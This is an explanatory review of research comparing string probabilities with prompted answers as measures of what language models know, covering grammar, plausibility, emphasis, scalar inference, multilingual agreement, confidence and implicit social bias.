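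Measuring string probabilities directly was nearly always the most accurate method. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when given an instruction. Prompted judgments of grammar improved when the model saw both sentences together, at least in the models that did better than chance. The item-by-item correlation between the two measures generally weakened as the task and the prompt became less like next-word prediction.

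Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the rule. Other researchers had recently inferred such gaps in knowledge from GPT-3's and ChatGPT's answers to questions.

A small follow-up in Chinese gave the opposite result for the choice between two sentences. GPT-3.5 was right about 60% of the time by string probability and about 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, was poor at scoring a Chinese sentence without context, and that the Chinese text of the prompt supplied some context.

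The results of the next comparison depended heavily on the choice of prompt. Kauf and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. Their hardest sentence pairs swapped two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The table gives the share of these pairs on which Mistral scored the more plausible sentence higher.

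| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | .82 | .73 |
| Prompt asking which of two sentences is more plausible | .63 | .84 |
| Longer prompt that first defines plausibility | .50 | .50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | .46 | .61 |

A researcher who used only the first prompt would conclude that instruction tuning had greatly improved Mistral's knowledge of what is plausible, but string probabilities suggest that tuning somewhat reduced it. With the longer prompt, neither version seems to have any such knowledge, since .50 is chance performance.

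Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt, including the one that worked well for Mistral. They scored between .71 and .79 on the same pairs when measured by string probability, well above chance but below the .95 that people reached. Their failure on the prompts was therefore weak evidence of what they had learned.

String probability is also more than one measure, because the researcher has to choose which part of the text to score. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail". This makes sense if the preceding sentence says that the girl dressed up as a canary, but not if it only mentions a cute child. Depending on the model, the key word (here "beak") was more probable in the sensible context in 90 to 99% of items, while the whole sentence was more probable in that context in only 76 to 84%. The models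 apparently adjust once "beak" has appeared, so the yellow tail is no longer very surprising in either context.

### Larger models and the order of the answers

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using about 1,050 pairs of English sentences and eight prompts. Both measures were accurate. String probability was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more.

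Both measures were highly accurate, but they often disagreed about particular sentences. Song and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about .25. Kappa is 0 when two measures agree only as often as chance would produce, given how often each is right, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose each measure is right on 90 of 100 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 pairs. With a kappa of .25, they would agree on 86 or 87, and only about three of the ten pairs each measure got wrong would be the same. Two researchers using different measures could therefore report the same overall accuracy for a model and still disagree about which constructions it has trouble with.

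Some of the disagreement comes from the order of the answers. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave 19 open models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one standard and one not. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the labels A and B between the sentences. Ten of the models favoured the same letter on more than 95% of pairs, whichever sentence it labelled.

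The researchers argue that a prompted score from such a model measures its preference for a position, not its knowledge of grammar. That is true of the letters the model would write, but less true of the score the researchers computed, which averages the log odds of the right answer over both orders. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 3 to the log odds of A, and its knowledge adds 1 to the log odds of the right letter. The log odds of the right answer are then 3 + 1 = 4 when A is right and −3 + 1 = −2 when B is right. The model would write A both times, but the preference cancels out in the average, which is 1, the amount its knowledge adds.

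This explains how the base version of Gemma 3 12B could choose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet be right on 84.6% by its averaged score. String probability was right on 80.1%. A model that answered purely by position would average about 50%. Gemma's answers therefore contained information about grammar, but someone reading only its text would have missed most of it.

Only four models, all instruction-tuned and with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered consistently enough across the two orders to meet the standard that Babarytskyi and colleagues had set in advance. The two measures did not differ significantly in three of these models, and string probability did slightly better in the fourth, Gemma 3 4B (76.6% against 73.1%). Even fairly small models can therefore show little or no gap between the measures if they answer consistently.

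The study also found a case where string probability seriously underestimated a model. Ukrainian names change form when the speaker addresses someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". Lapa, an instruction-tuned model adapted to Ukrainian, gave the correct form the higher probability in only 58% of the 300 pairs that tested this. But its prompted judgments were right on 98.6% of all the study's pairs, so they included only about 20 errors. Even if all of those errors were on forms of address, the prompted judgments were right on at least 93% of the 300 pairs.

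Length probably explains much of this gap, because the correct forms usually have more tokens. When the researchers divided the log probability by the number of tokens, the base version of Lapa's score on forms of address rose from 56% to 95%. Common usage can also lower scores. On some phrases, the models gave a higher probability to a popular borrowing from Russian than to the standard Ukrainian expression. That is a good prediction if most people write the borrowing, but a test of standard Ukrainian counts it as an error.

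### Sentences that a model would rarely write

Emphasis can decide whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test used 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in emphasis, and one sentence in each pair fit the preceding text. For example, the reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" should stress "senator", not "book".

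Pasternak marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and compared three measures. The first was the string probability of each sentence as the model's own continuation. The second was a forced choice between the two sentences, in both orders, and the third was a yes/no question about one sentence at a time. Each kind of prompt had two versions.

String probabilities were more accurate than chance in all 17 models, and more accurate than both kinds of prompt in the smaller ones. Larger models did better on the forced choice, which was significantly more accurate than string probability in five of the 34 combinations of model and forced-choice prompt. Four of these involved Gemma 4 models with at least 12 billion parameters, and their margins were wide. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, scored 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with the other, the two highest scores in the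 experiment. Larger models also did slightly better than chance when Pasternak removed the preceding text, perhaps because some words are more natural to stress than others, but the advantage was far too small to explain their results.

Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising a word unless the conversation gives them a reason to. Both sentences in a pair are then improbable, which can obscure the effect of the context. In a forced choice, the prompt already contains the emphasis, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have produced it.

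If this is right, stranger markings should harm string probability more than forced choice. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markings with ten markers made of random symbols. Each marker's symbols appeared before the stressed word and in reverse order after it, so "book" might become "@#;book;#@".

Accuracy generally fell, but it fell less for forced choice, which now beat string probability significantly in 12 of the 34 combinations, up from five. String probability had often started higher and so had more room to fall, but forced choice still fell less when Pasternak controlled for accuracy in the first experiment. String probability remained above chance in every model, so what the models had learned about emphasis was not limited to familiar markings.

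The experiment supports the prediction better than it supports the explanation. In forced choice, unlike in string probability, the emphasis is in the prompt and the model sees both sentences at once. Yes/no questions also put the emphasis in the prompt, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance with the random markers. Seeing the sentences side by side may therefore matter more than who produces the emphasis. Pasternak considers this possibility but notes that the yes/no prompts may simply have been poor.

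### A comparison with problems on both sides

When someone says a film is good, listeners often infer that it isn't excellent, because the speaker could have used the stronger word. Linguists call this a scalar inference. Its strength varies, and people infer "not all" from "some" more readily than "not hot" from "warm".

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether models make inferences such as "not excellent" from "good". It used three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), with 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences. The direct score compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The prompts asked the model either whether it could conclude each of those two sentences from "The movie is good", or to choose between them.

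Prompting was usually more accurate, especially in Qwen2. Correlations between direct and prompted scores were mostly between .10 and .25, and some were negative. This appears to reverse Hu and Levy's result, but both scores have problems.

The direct score is confounded by negation and length. The two sentences have opposite messages, so the probability of the message doesn't cancel when we compare them, and only one contains the extra word "not". People who have just praised a film are also more likely to add praise than to limit it. The negated sentence may therefore have a low probability because few people would write it next, even if the model captures the inference.

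A neutral baseline, like the one Holtzman and colleagues used, would help to separate the two. Suppose that after "The movie is good", the log probability is −9 for "The movie is not excellent" and −6 for "The movie is excellent". Cho's score counts this as a failure. But if the values after a neutral sentence are −12 and −7, then "The movie is good" has raised the log probability of the negated sentence by 3 and that of the other by only 1, which is the direction the inference predicts.

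In the prompted choices, the expected sentence was always option 1, and Cho reports no test with the order reversed, so a model that always answered 1 would score 100%. In eight of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and choice prompt, accuracy was almost the same for every pair of words. People's inferences vary from pair to pair, so this uniform accuracy could easily come from a bias towards answering 1.

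The yes/no prompts are better evidence. Their score subtracts the log probability of "yes" for one sentence from that for the other, so a general tendency to answer yes cancels out. With these prompts, Qwen2's accuracy did vary between word pairs, and it was still higher than with string probability. A real advantage for prompting is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown as long as the direct score includes the penalty for "not". Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a closer match with people, because the scoring treats the inference as correct even for words where people often don't draw it.

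### Post-training and other languages

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages. Their 121,305 sentence pairs test agreement, as in "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". They compared base models with post-trained (instruction-tuned) versions. The table gives the average accuracy across languages for the largest post-trained model in each of six families.

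| Post-trained model | String probability | Prompted judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Mean | 78.3% | 69.6% |

The models score fairly similarly on string probability but very differently when prompted. Some of that spread may come from answer order. Chen and Jumelet asked about each pair once and balanced the position of the right answer across the set, so a model that always answers "1" scores about 50% however much grammar it has learned. Averaging each pair over both orders would cancel this preference.

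Gemma 4 31B is the exception because its string-probability accuracy fell sharply after post-training, from 85.6% in the base model to 76.1%. Its prompted accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 82.3%. For post-trained models, Chen and Jumelet scored each sentence in the chat format, without any instruction before it. A chat model is unlikely to produce an isolated sentence about unfinished details, so this may be another case of Pasternak's problem with text that a model would rarely write. Introducing the sentence with a short cue such as "The following is a sentence in German" raised Gemma 4's string-probability accuracy to 79.8%. The developers have not published enough about their post-training to show why this family lost so much more than the others.

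The gap between the measures also depends on how much web text a language has. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, string probability scored about 23 percentage points higher than prompting in the seven languages with the most web text, but only 3.5 points higher in the 36 with the least. The gap was small in those 36 languages because the model showed little knowledge of them by either measure, and even string probability was close to chance.

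For these rarer languages, string probability without context can also underestimate what a model knows. A cue in the language of the test sentence helped most where text was scarce and made almost no difference in the most common languages. Hu and Levy had offered a similar explanation for their Chinese result.

### A question in place of an unfinished sentence

The same issue arises outside grammar. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories about false beliefs. In one, David leaves some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the score is the log odds of "garage" against "fridge". In the control version, David is there when Marta moves the wine. The test used 192 passages, with 16 versions of each of 12 stories.

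In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended significantly on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best model was right on 74.5% of passages, compared with about 83% for people. Trott and colleagues concluded that a model can learn some sensitivity to what others believe from text alone, but less than people show.

Unfinished sentences might put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, since developers train them to answer questions. The researchers therefore retested the 21 instruction-tuned models with questions such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain. The best models did not improve, and no model reached the human level in either format.

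However, this is a weak test of whether asking a model a question gives different results from measuring its string probabilities, because the model was completing almost the same sentence both times. In the question format, the researchers began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" and again compared the probabilities of the two places. Adding a question made little difference to these models' probabilities, but the result doesn't show what they would have answered if they had written the whole reply themselves.

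### Which measure was more accurate

Model size does not determine which measure does better. Among the largest post-trained models in the multilingual study, for example, prompting did better in Gemma 4 31B and string probability in Qwen3.5 35B. The table gives the most plausible reasons, but only the one for emphasis has been tested directly in an experiment.

| Task | Models | More accurate measure | Likely reason |
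|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, plausibility and grammar in English | Flan-T5 up to 3 billion parameters, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Usually string probability | Early models were poor at answering questions about language |
| English grammar | 1.5 to 405 billion | String probability below 70 billion, prompting from 70 billion | Larger models cope better with the question |
| Plausibility with two people swapped | 7 billion | String probability, except for instruction-tuned Mistral with one prompt | A prompt that suits one model may not suit another |
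| Standard Ukrainian | Four consistent models, 4 to 8 billion | No significant difference in three, string probability in one | These models answer mostly by content, not position |
| Emphasis | 0.6 to 35 billion | String probability in small models, forced choice in larger Gemma 4 models | Models rarely emphasise words unprompted, and seeing both sentences helps |
| Scalar inference | Flan-T5, and Qwen2 up to 7 billion | Usually prompting, by an uncertain margin | "Not" lowers the direct score, and a fixed answer order may raise the prompted one |
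| Agreement in 101 languages | Largest post-trained model of six families, 3 to 35 billion | String probability in five, prompting in Gemma 4 31B | Post-training harmed Gemma 4's string probabilities more than its answers |
| False beliefs | 21 instruction-tuned models | Question format, by about 3 points | The format is closer to the models' training, but the scored sentence is nearly the same |

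## Where do measures disagree about a model's answers, beliefs and social bias?

Measures can disagree even about which option a model picks in a multiple-choice test. One measure is the letter the model chooses in its written reply. The other is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the first token of the reply. Many benchmarks use the second because it takes little compute and nobody has to interpret text.

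### The first token and the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option that instruction-tuned models gave the highest first-token probability with the answer they wrote out. In the worst cases, the two differed on more than 60% of the questions. The mismatch was especially common in models with a lot of conversational or safety training, and it persisted under stricter prompts that told the model to start with a letter.

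An opening phrase can hide a model's answer from the first-token method, as in Thelwall and Yang's "Score: 3" example, and it can also lead the method to pick a different answer. Suppose a model is about to write "Sure! The answer is C." At the first token, "Sure" has a probability of .97, A has .015, C has .005, B and D have .002 each, and other tokens share the rest. The first-token method picks A, with a normalised confidence of .015 / .024, or .63. But those four probabilities describe only replies that begin with a bare letter, which are 2.4% of the total. If the model chooses C in 90% of the replies that begin with "Sure", the overall probability of a written C is at least .97 × .9 + .005, or about .88.

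Refusals cause a different error. A model that is about to write "I can't help with that" still gives each answer letter some small probability. The first-token method records the most probable letter as the model's answer, even though the model refuses to answer.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences on MMLU, a large exam with four options per question. They asked four models to reply with a single letter.

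| Model | Questions on which the methods disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing when its answer was read from the first token. It usually began its reply with "Answer:", and the Llama models began with a space. Reading a later token helped slightly, but the written answers were still more robust when the researchers shuffled the options or added typing errors. Mistral usually started with the letter of its answer, so its first-token and written-answer scores were almost the same.

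These models are old, but newer ones can also put most of their probability on one opening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of .995 on a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to begin with a less likely token, it solved nearly as many problems. For this model, the probability of the opening is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer will be right.

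Researchers can take the simple precaution of adding up the probability of all the valid answers before comparing them, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did to check for competing wordings. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) did this for models that had to choose a number. For one range of numbers, the total probability of a valid bare number ranged from .211 to almost 1 in the instruction-tuned conditions that the study kept for its main analysis, and fell as low as .002 in those it left out. In one condition, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid numbers a total probability of less than .0001, even though the researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Ranking the numbers in that condition would mean comparing replies the model almost never gives.

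### Two scores for misgendering

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared probabilities and text more thoroughly. They studied misgendering, which means referring to someone with the wrong pronoun or other gendered words. They converted three existing datasets, each of which came with only one way of scoring, so that all three could be scored both ways.

Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of passages with a blank. One passage gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Aamari as stoic, and leaves out the pronoun at the start of the next sentence. For the probability score, the researchers checked which of four pronouns (he, she, they or xe) made the whole passage most probable. For a text score, they cut the passage off before the blank, let the model continue, and checked the first pronoun it wrote. In another version, they filled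 in the correct pronoun and let the model continue from the end of the passage.

The third dataset, TANGO, consists of openings for the model to continue, such as a sentence about an actor called Jaime who uses the pronoun "they". Here the researchers worked in the other direction, taking the model's continuation, shortening it until it contained a single pronoun, and replacing that pronoun with a blank.

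They tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, each with at least 7 billion parameters. The two scores conflicted on 20.2% of the items overall and 24.2% of those with "xe". For the passages in MISGENDERED, the correlation between the scores ranged from −.05 to .18, depending on the model and pronoun, and most values were close to zero. RUFF gave similar results. In TANGO, the correlations were much higher, between .40 and .76.

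Two scores can agree on most items and still be uncorrelated. The table shows two invented sets of 100 passages.

| | Both right | Only probability right | Only text right | Both wrong | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rare | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 77% | 0 |
| Errors common | 50 | 10 | 13 | 27 | 77% | .52 |

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts in order, the correlation is:

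(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

In the first row, *ad* and *bc* are both 76, so the correlation is zero. The model is right on 95 passages by probability and on 80 by text, so the two measures would agree 77% of the time by chance. Subramonian and colleagues attribute their near-zero correlations to this imbalance between right and wrong answers. In the most extreme case, Mixtral-8x22B was right by probability on every "xe" passage in MISGENDERED, so those results did not vary and could not be correlated with the text results.

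Imbalance also limits how high a correlation can be. With 5 errors by one score and 20 by the other, the correlation can't exceed .46, even if all 5 errors are among the 20. So a low correlation doesn't always mean the scores measure different things. But most of the correlations in MISGENDERED were so close to zero that a model's errors by one score hardly helped to predict its errors by the other.

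The correlations are higher in TANGO partly because both scores concern the same pronoun in the same text. If a model has just written "she" and continued the sentence, "she" will often be the most probable word for the blank. In MISGENDERED, the model writes its own sentence, which may have little in common with the one in the dataset. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that the models would rarely write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF. This suggestion resembles Pasternak's explanation for emphasis.

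Chance also contributes to the disagreement. The researchers sampled five continuations of each passage, and a model often used the right pronoun in some and the wrong one in others, but the correlations used only the first continuation.

The text score also has errors. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the score missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and counted pronouns that referred to somebody else. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name, particularly Llama 70B with "xe". Neither automatic score could detect that some texts misgendered people without using a wrong pronoun, for example by calling Elizabeth a girl after the prompt had given Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him.

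### Stated and revealed probabilities

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues compared two ways to find out what a model has learned about chance. For the "stated answer", they asked a multiple-choice question, such as how likely a die is to land on 2. For the "revealed belief", they described a fair die, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible numbers.

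When all outcomes were equally likely, the stated answers were almost always right, but the revealed probabilities were uneven and usually favoured the first option, such as 1 on a die or A in a list. With other tasks the pattern could reverse. The table gives four results for Llama-3-70B. The error in the revealed probabilities is the largest difference, across all outcomes, between the model's probability and the true one.

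| Task | Largest error in revealed probabilities | Probability of a wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads from three coins | .30 | .00 |
| Second roll of a die, after a 1 on the first | .21 | .01 |
| Sum of two four-sided dice | .07 | 1.00 |
| One roll, known to be even and greater than 2 | .10 | 1.00 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that revealed probabilities handle partial information better, as in the last row. The models assigned a probability close to zero to numbers that the text had ruled out, but often chose the wrong option when asked.

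The two columns aren't on the same scale, however. The most likely sum of two four-sided dice is 5, with a probability of .25, so a model that gave all seven possible sums the same probability (.14) would have a largest error of only .11. An error of .07 is therefore not much better than treating every sum as equally likely, although it looks excellent next to 1.00.

The word "belief" may also make compatible results look contradictory. After "The die lands on face", the model predicts what a writer would put next, and writers don't choose numbers at random. A model could learn that writers favour certain numbers and also that a fair die is equally likely to land on any face. The uneven probabilities still matter to anyone who uses a model to simulate random choices. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that uneven choices of number came mainly from the model's own distribution and not from the sampling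 settings.

The two studies' findings about instruction tuning are also consistent. In Mondal and colleagues' experiments, the revealed probabilities of base models were at least as accurate as those of their instruction-tuned versions. The later study attributes models' preferences for particular numbers largely to instruction tuning, which created some of these preferences and strengthened others.

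### Five estimates of confidence

There are even more ways to measure how confident a model is about a fact. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compared five of them in eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families:

- asking the model to state its confidence as a number;
- asking whether a statement is true and reading the probability of "Yes";
- averaging the log probabilities of the tokens in the statement;
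- sampling ten answers to a question and checking how well they agree;
- training a probe on the model's activations.

The first test used 13,600 statements, half of them true, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", and half false, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". Sampling doesn't apply to complete statements, so this test compared the other four methods. The probe separated true from false best in nearly every model. On a scale where guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1, it beat the average log probability by about .3. Stated numerical confidence worked nearly as well as the probe in only one model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

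The second test was to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The probe did best again, and in all but one model the other methods did little better than chance, or worse. The researchers had to compute the log probability from the question's tokens, since there was no answer yet. That measures how unusual the question is, which may have little to do with whether the model can answer it.

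Mahaut and colleagues trained the probe on 54,000 statements labelled true or false, which gave it an unfair advantage over the other methods, since none of them needed labels. When they tested the probe on statements made from a different set of questions, its score fell by .15 to .31. It still separated true from false better than chance, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

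Rewording the statements hardly changed each method's overall score, but the probe's confidence in some individual facts varied widely between paraphrases, with a standard deviation of up to .5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure can therefore work well across thousands of facts and still be unreliable for individual facts. The models are several generations old, and Mahaut and colleagues expected stated confidence to catch up with probes as models became better at following instructions.

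### Two meanings of "implicit"

Psychologists use "implicit" for associations that arise automatically, often in people who sincerely reject the stereotype. Research on social bias usually uses the word in this sense, not for a signal read from a model's computation. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and names with two keys. If they respond faster when, say, male names and career words share a key, psychologists infer that they associate the two.

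Early versions of this test for language models did use implicit signals. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes tests that compared the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, or the probabilities it assigns to words that could fill a blank. Researchers can't access these numbers in many closed models, so they increasingly rely on prompts.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most influential of these prompts. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to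 "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or .43.

The researchers gave eight models a word association test covering 21 stereotypes, with more than 33,000 prompts, and found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on standard tests. For example, when a question about two people couldn't be answered from the text, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. But in one run of the association test, it paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

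This task is indirect because it doesn't ask for the model's opinion of either group, but the output is still explicit. Nothing shows that the association is automatic or hidden from the model. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), the researcher asked ChatGPT whether it could be wrong, and its reply identified the bias in its own list.

The standard direct test also allows the answer "not enough info", while the indirect association test asks for a name after every word. A model that declines to judge whenever it can will look unbiased on the standard test but may still look biased on the association test. Bai and colleagues' other test asked models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. Models refused about 20% of these requests but none of the word lists, and their decisions were less biased than their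 word associations.

Later work has found the same gap for other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but that their word associations mostly linked negative words with "transgender" in both English and Spanish.

### Indirect cues

In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), Vedula, Anghan and colleagues changed only how the prompt identifies people. The explicit version describes an old man and a younger man, and asks who has trouble remembering things. The implicit version calls them Person A and Person B and mentions that one has wrinkles and the other has smooth skin. In the ambiguous contexts, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The researchers used 60 cues that human raters reliably linked to a group.

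In ambiguous contexts, eight open-weight models had bias scores between .01 and .08 with explicit labels and between .23 and .39 with implicit cues. Three closed models showed no such general gap. They scored .02 to .12 with labels and .03 to .10 with cues, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku was more biased with cues (.10 against .02). The researchers tested the closed models on a much smaller sample, but the result is a good reason not to generalize the finding to all language models.

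The sixfold difference in the open models is easy to misread, because the score combines two things:

bias score = (share of questions answered) × (stereotyped share of answers − opposite share)

The open models should have replied "unknown" to the ambiguous questions, but they answered about 13% of them with explicit labels and about 73% with implicit cues. Dividing the average bias scores by these shares gives about .4 in both conditions, which means roughly 70% of the answers matched the stereotype. This is approximate because the published scores are averages over several social groups. With implicit cues, then, the models mostly stopped abstaining, but their answers were hardly more stereotyped. GPT-5-mini also answered far more questions with cues, yet its bias score went down.

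Vedula and colleagues included a control in which the cues were irrelevant, such as a blue pen. The open models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentences alone didn't cause the errors. But a model might treat wrinkles as a hint about someone's memory just because the question mentions them, which is unlikely with a blue pen. A cue that seems relevant but has nothing to do with a social group would help separate stereotyping from a general willingness to guess. Prompts with five worked examples and an instruction to be fair lowered the average bias score from .31 to .06, partly by showing the models when "unknown" was the right answer.

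Bias also varied widely between groups, which an overall score can't show. The average score with implicit cues was .60 for caste but .11 for religion, and several models scored near zero for gender.

### What reasoning changes

If the association test measured something automatic, reasoning before answering might bring a model's answers closer to those on direct tests. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the association test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the average score fell from .59 to .18 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from .41 to .13 for OpenAI's models. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (.52 to .49) or Llama 3.3 70B (.46 both times).

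The result for Claude is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, and these two models may differ in ways other than reasoning. For Llama, they could only ask the model to think step by step.

A second experiment used words without any social content. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but "cause" tends to be used with bad things, such as damage, and "restore" with good things, such as peace. When asked directly, the models rated both kinds of word as similarly neutral, but they tended to pair words like "cause" with negative words and words like "restore" with positive ones. Reasoning didn't reduce this tendency in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, it lets some models apply what they learned in training about fairness to social groups. Apsel and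 Jones caution that a lower score may mean less bias or only a more acceptable answer on this test.

### Dutch street language, in people and models

In people, direct and indirect measures of bias often disagree, and Apsel and Jones describe the correlations between them as consistently weak. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the measures also disagree in models. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch with many words from the languages of migrant communities, such as "doekoe" for money.

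Eighty-three people took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that measured how strongly they associated Straattaal with names typical of people with a migration background. They also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on a scale from "without" to "with migration background". Most people showed the association on both measures, but the two measures correlated at only .19, which was not statistically significant. Seven models did the same rating task and Bai and colleagues' word-association test. Their two scores correlated at .58, and more strongly when the prompt named the language varieties and social groups (reported as .67 in one part of the paper and .73 in another).

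Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people have separate automatic and deliberate processes, while a model's two scores draw on the same learned associations. That may be right, but the difference between people and models could also come from how they were measured. The human measures were a reaction time and a rating, while the models' measures were both written answers, so the models' two measures were more alike in method.

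The models also differed from one another much more than the people did. Their association scores ranged from .05 for Qwen3-30B to .87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and a correlation is easier to detect when scores are spread out. The researchers also ran each model with an instruction to answer as a Straattaal user, with an instruction to answer as a non-user, and with neither. Answering as a user lowered both the association scores and the ratings, so some of the correlation may arise because the models followed the same instruction in both tasks.

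To find out whether the word-association test measures anything automatic, Oldenhof and colleagues gave it to 40 more people. The average score was .84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants assigned every word to the stereotypical name. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. Their scores didn't correlate significantly with ratings either, but so many scores were at the maximum that there was little variation to correlate.

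At least in people, a high score on this test can therefore come from recognising a stereotype and applying it on purpose. Studies also report different kinds of disagreement. Bai and colleagues found a difference in *level*, with little bias on direct tests and much more on indirect ones. The correlations in the Dutch study concern *rank*, or whether the models that score highest on one test also score highest on the other. Every model could score far higher on the indirect test than on the direct one, and the order of the models could still be the same on both.

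## Which measure should be believed when two disagree?

When string probabilities and prompted answers disagree, researchers have four options. They can trust string probabilities as the better record of what the model learned, attribute the disagreement to a prompt that made the task harder than necessary, or conclude that the two measures capture different abilities. They can also leave open whether the abilities differ and use whichever measure suits their purpose.

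### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most readers, for example, get lost in "The key that the guard that the thief bribed dropped was rusty". They know how to put one clause inside another, but this sentence overloads their working memory. With time and a pencil, they can usually work out that the guard dropped the key.

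Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, string probabilities correspond to competence and answers to prompts correspond to performance. On this view, a model that answers a grammar question wrongly may have learned the rule but be unable to use it when answering. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from research on false beliefs, where a base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

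In a 2023 article that Hu and Levy discuss, the linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argued that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy take his point to be that a model always computes its full next-token distribution from its parameters and the preceding text. Nothing in that process corresponds to a person running short of time or memory, so extra time would not help. In lecture slides, Katzir (2026) still lists competence and performance as one of two architectural considerations for language models.

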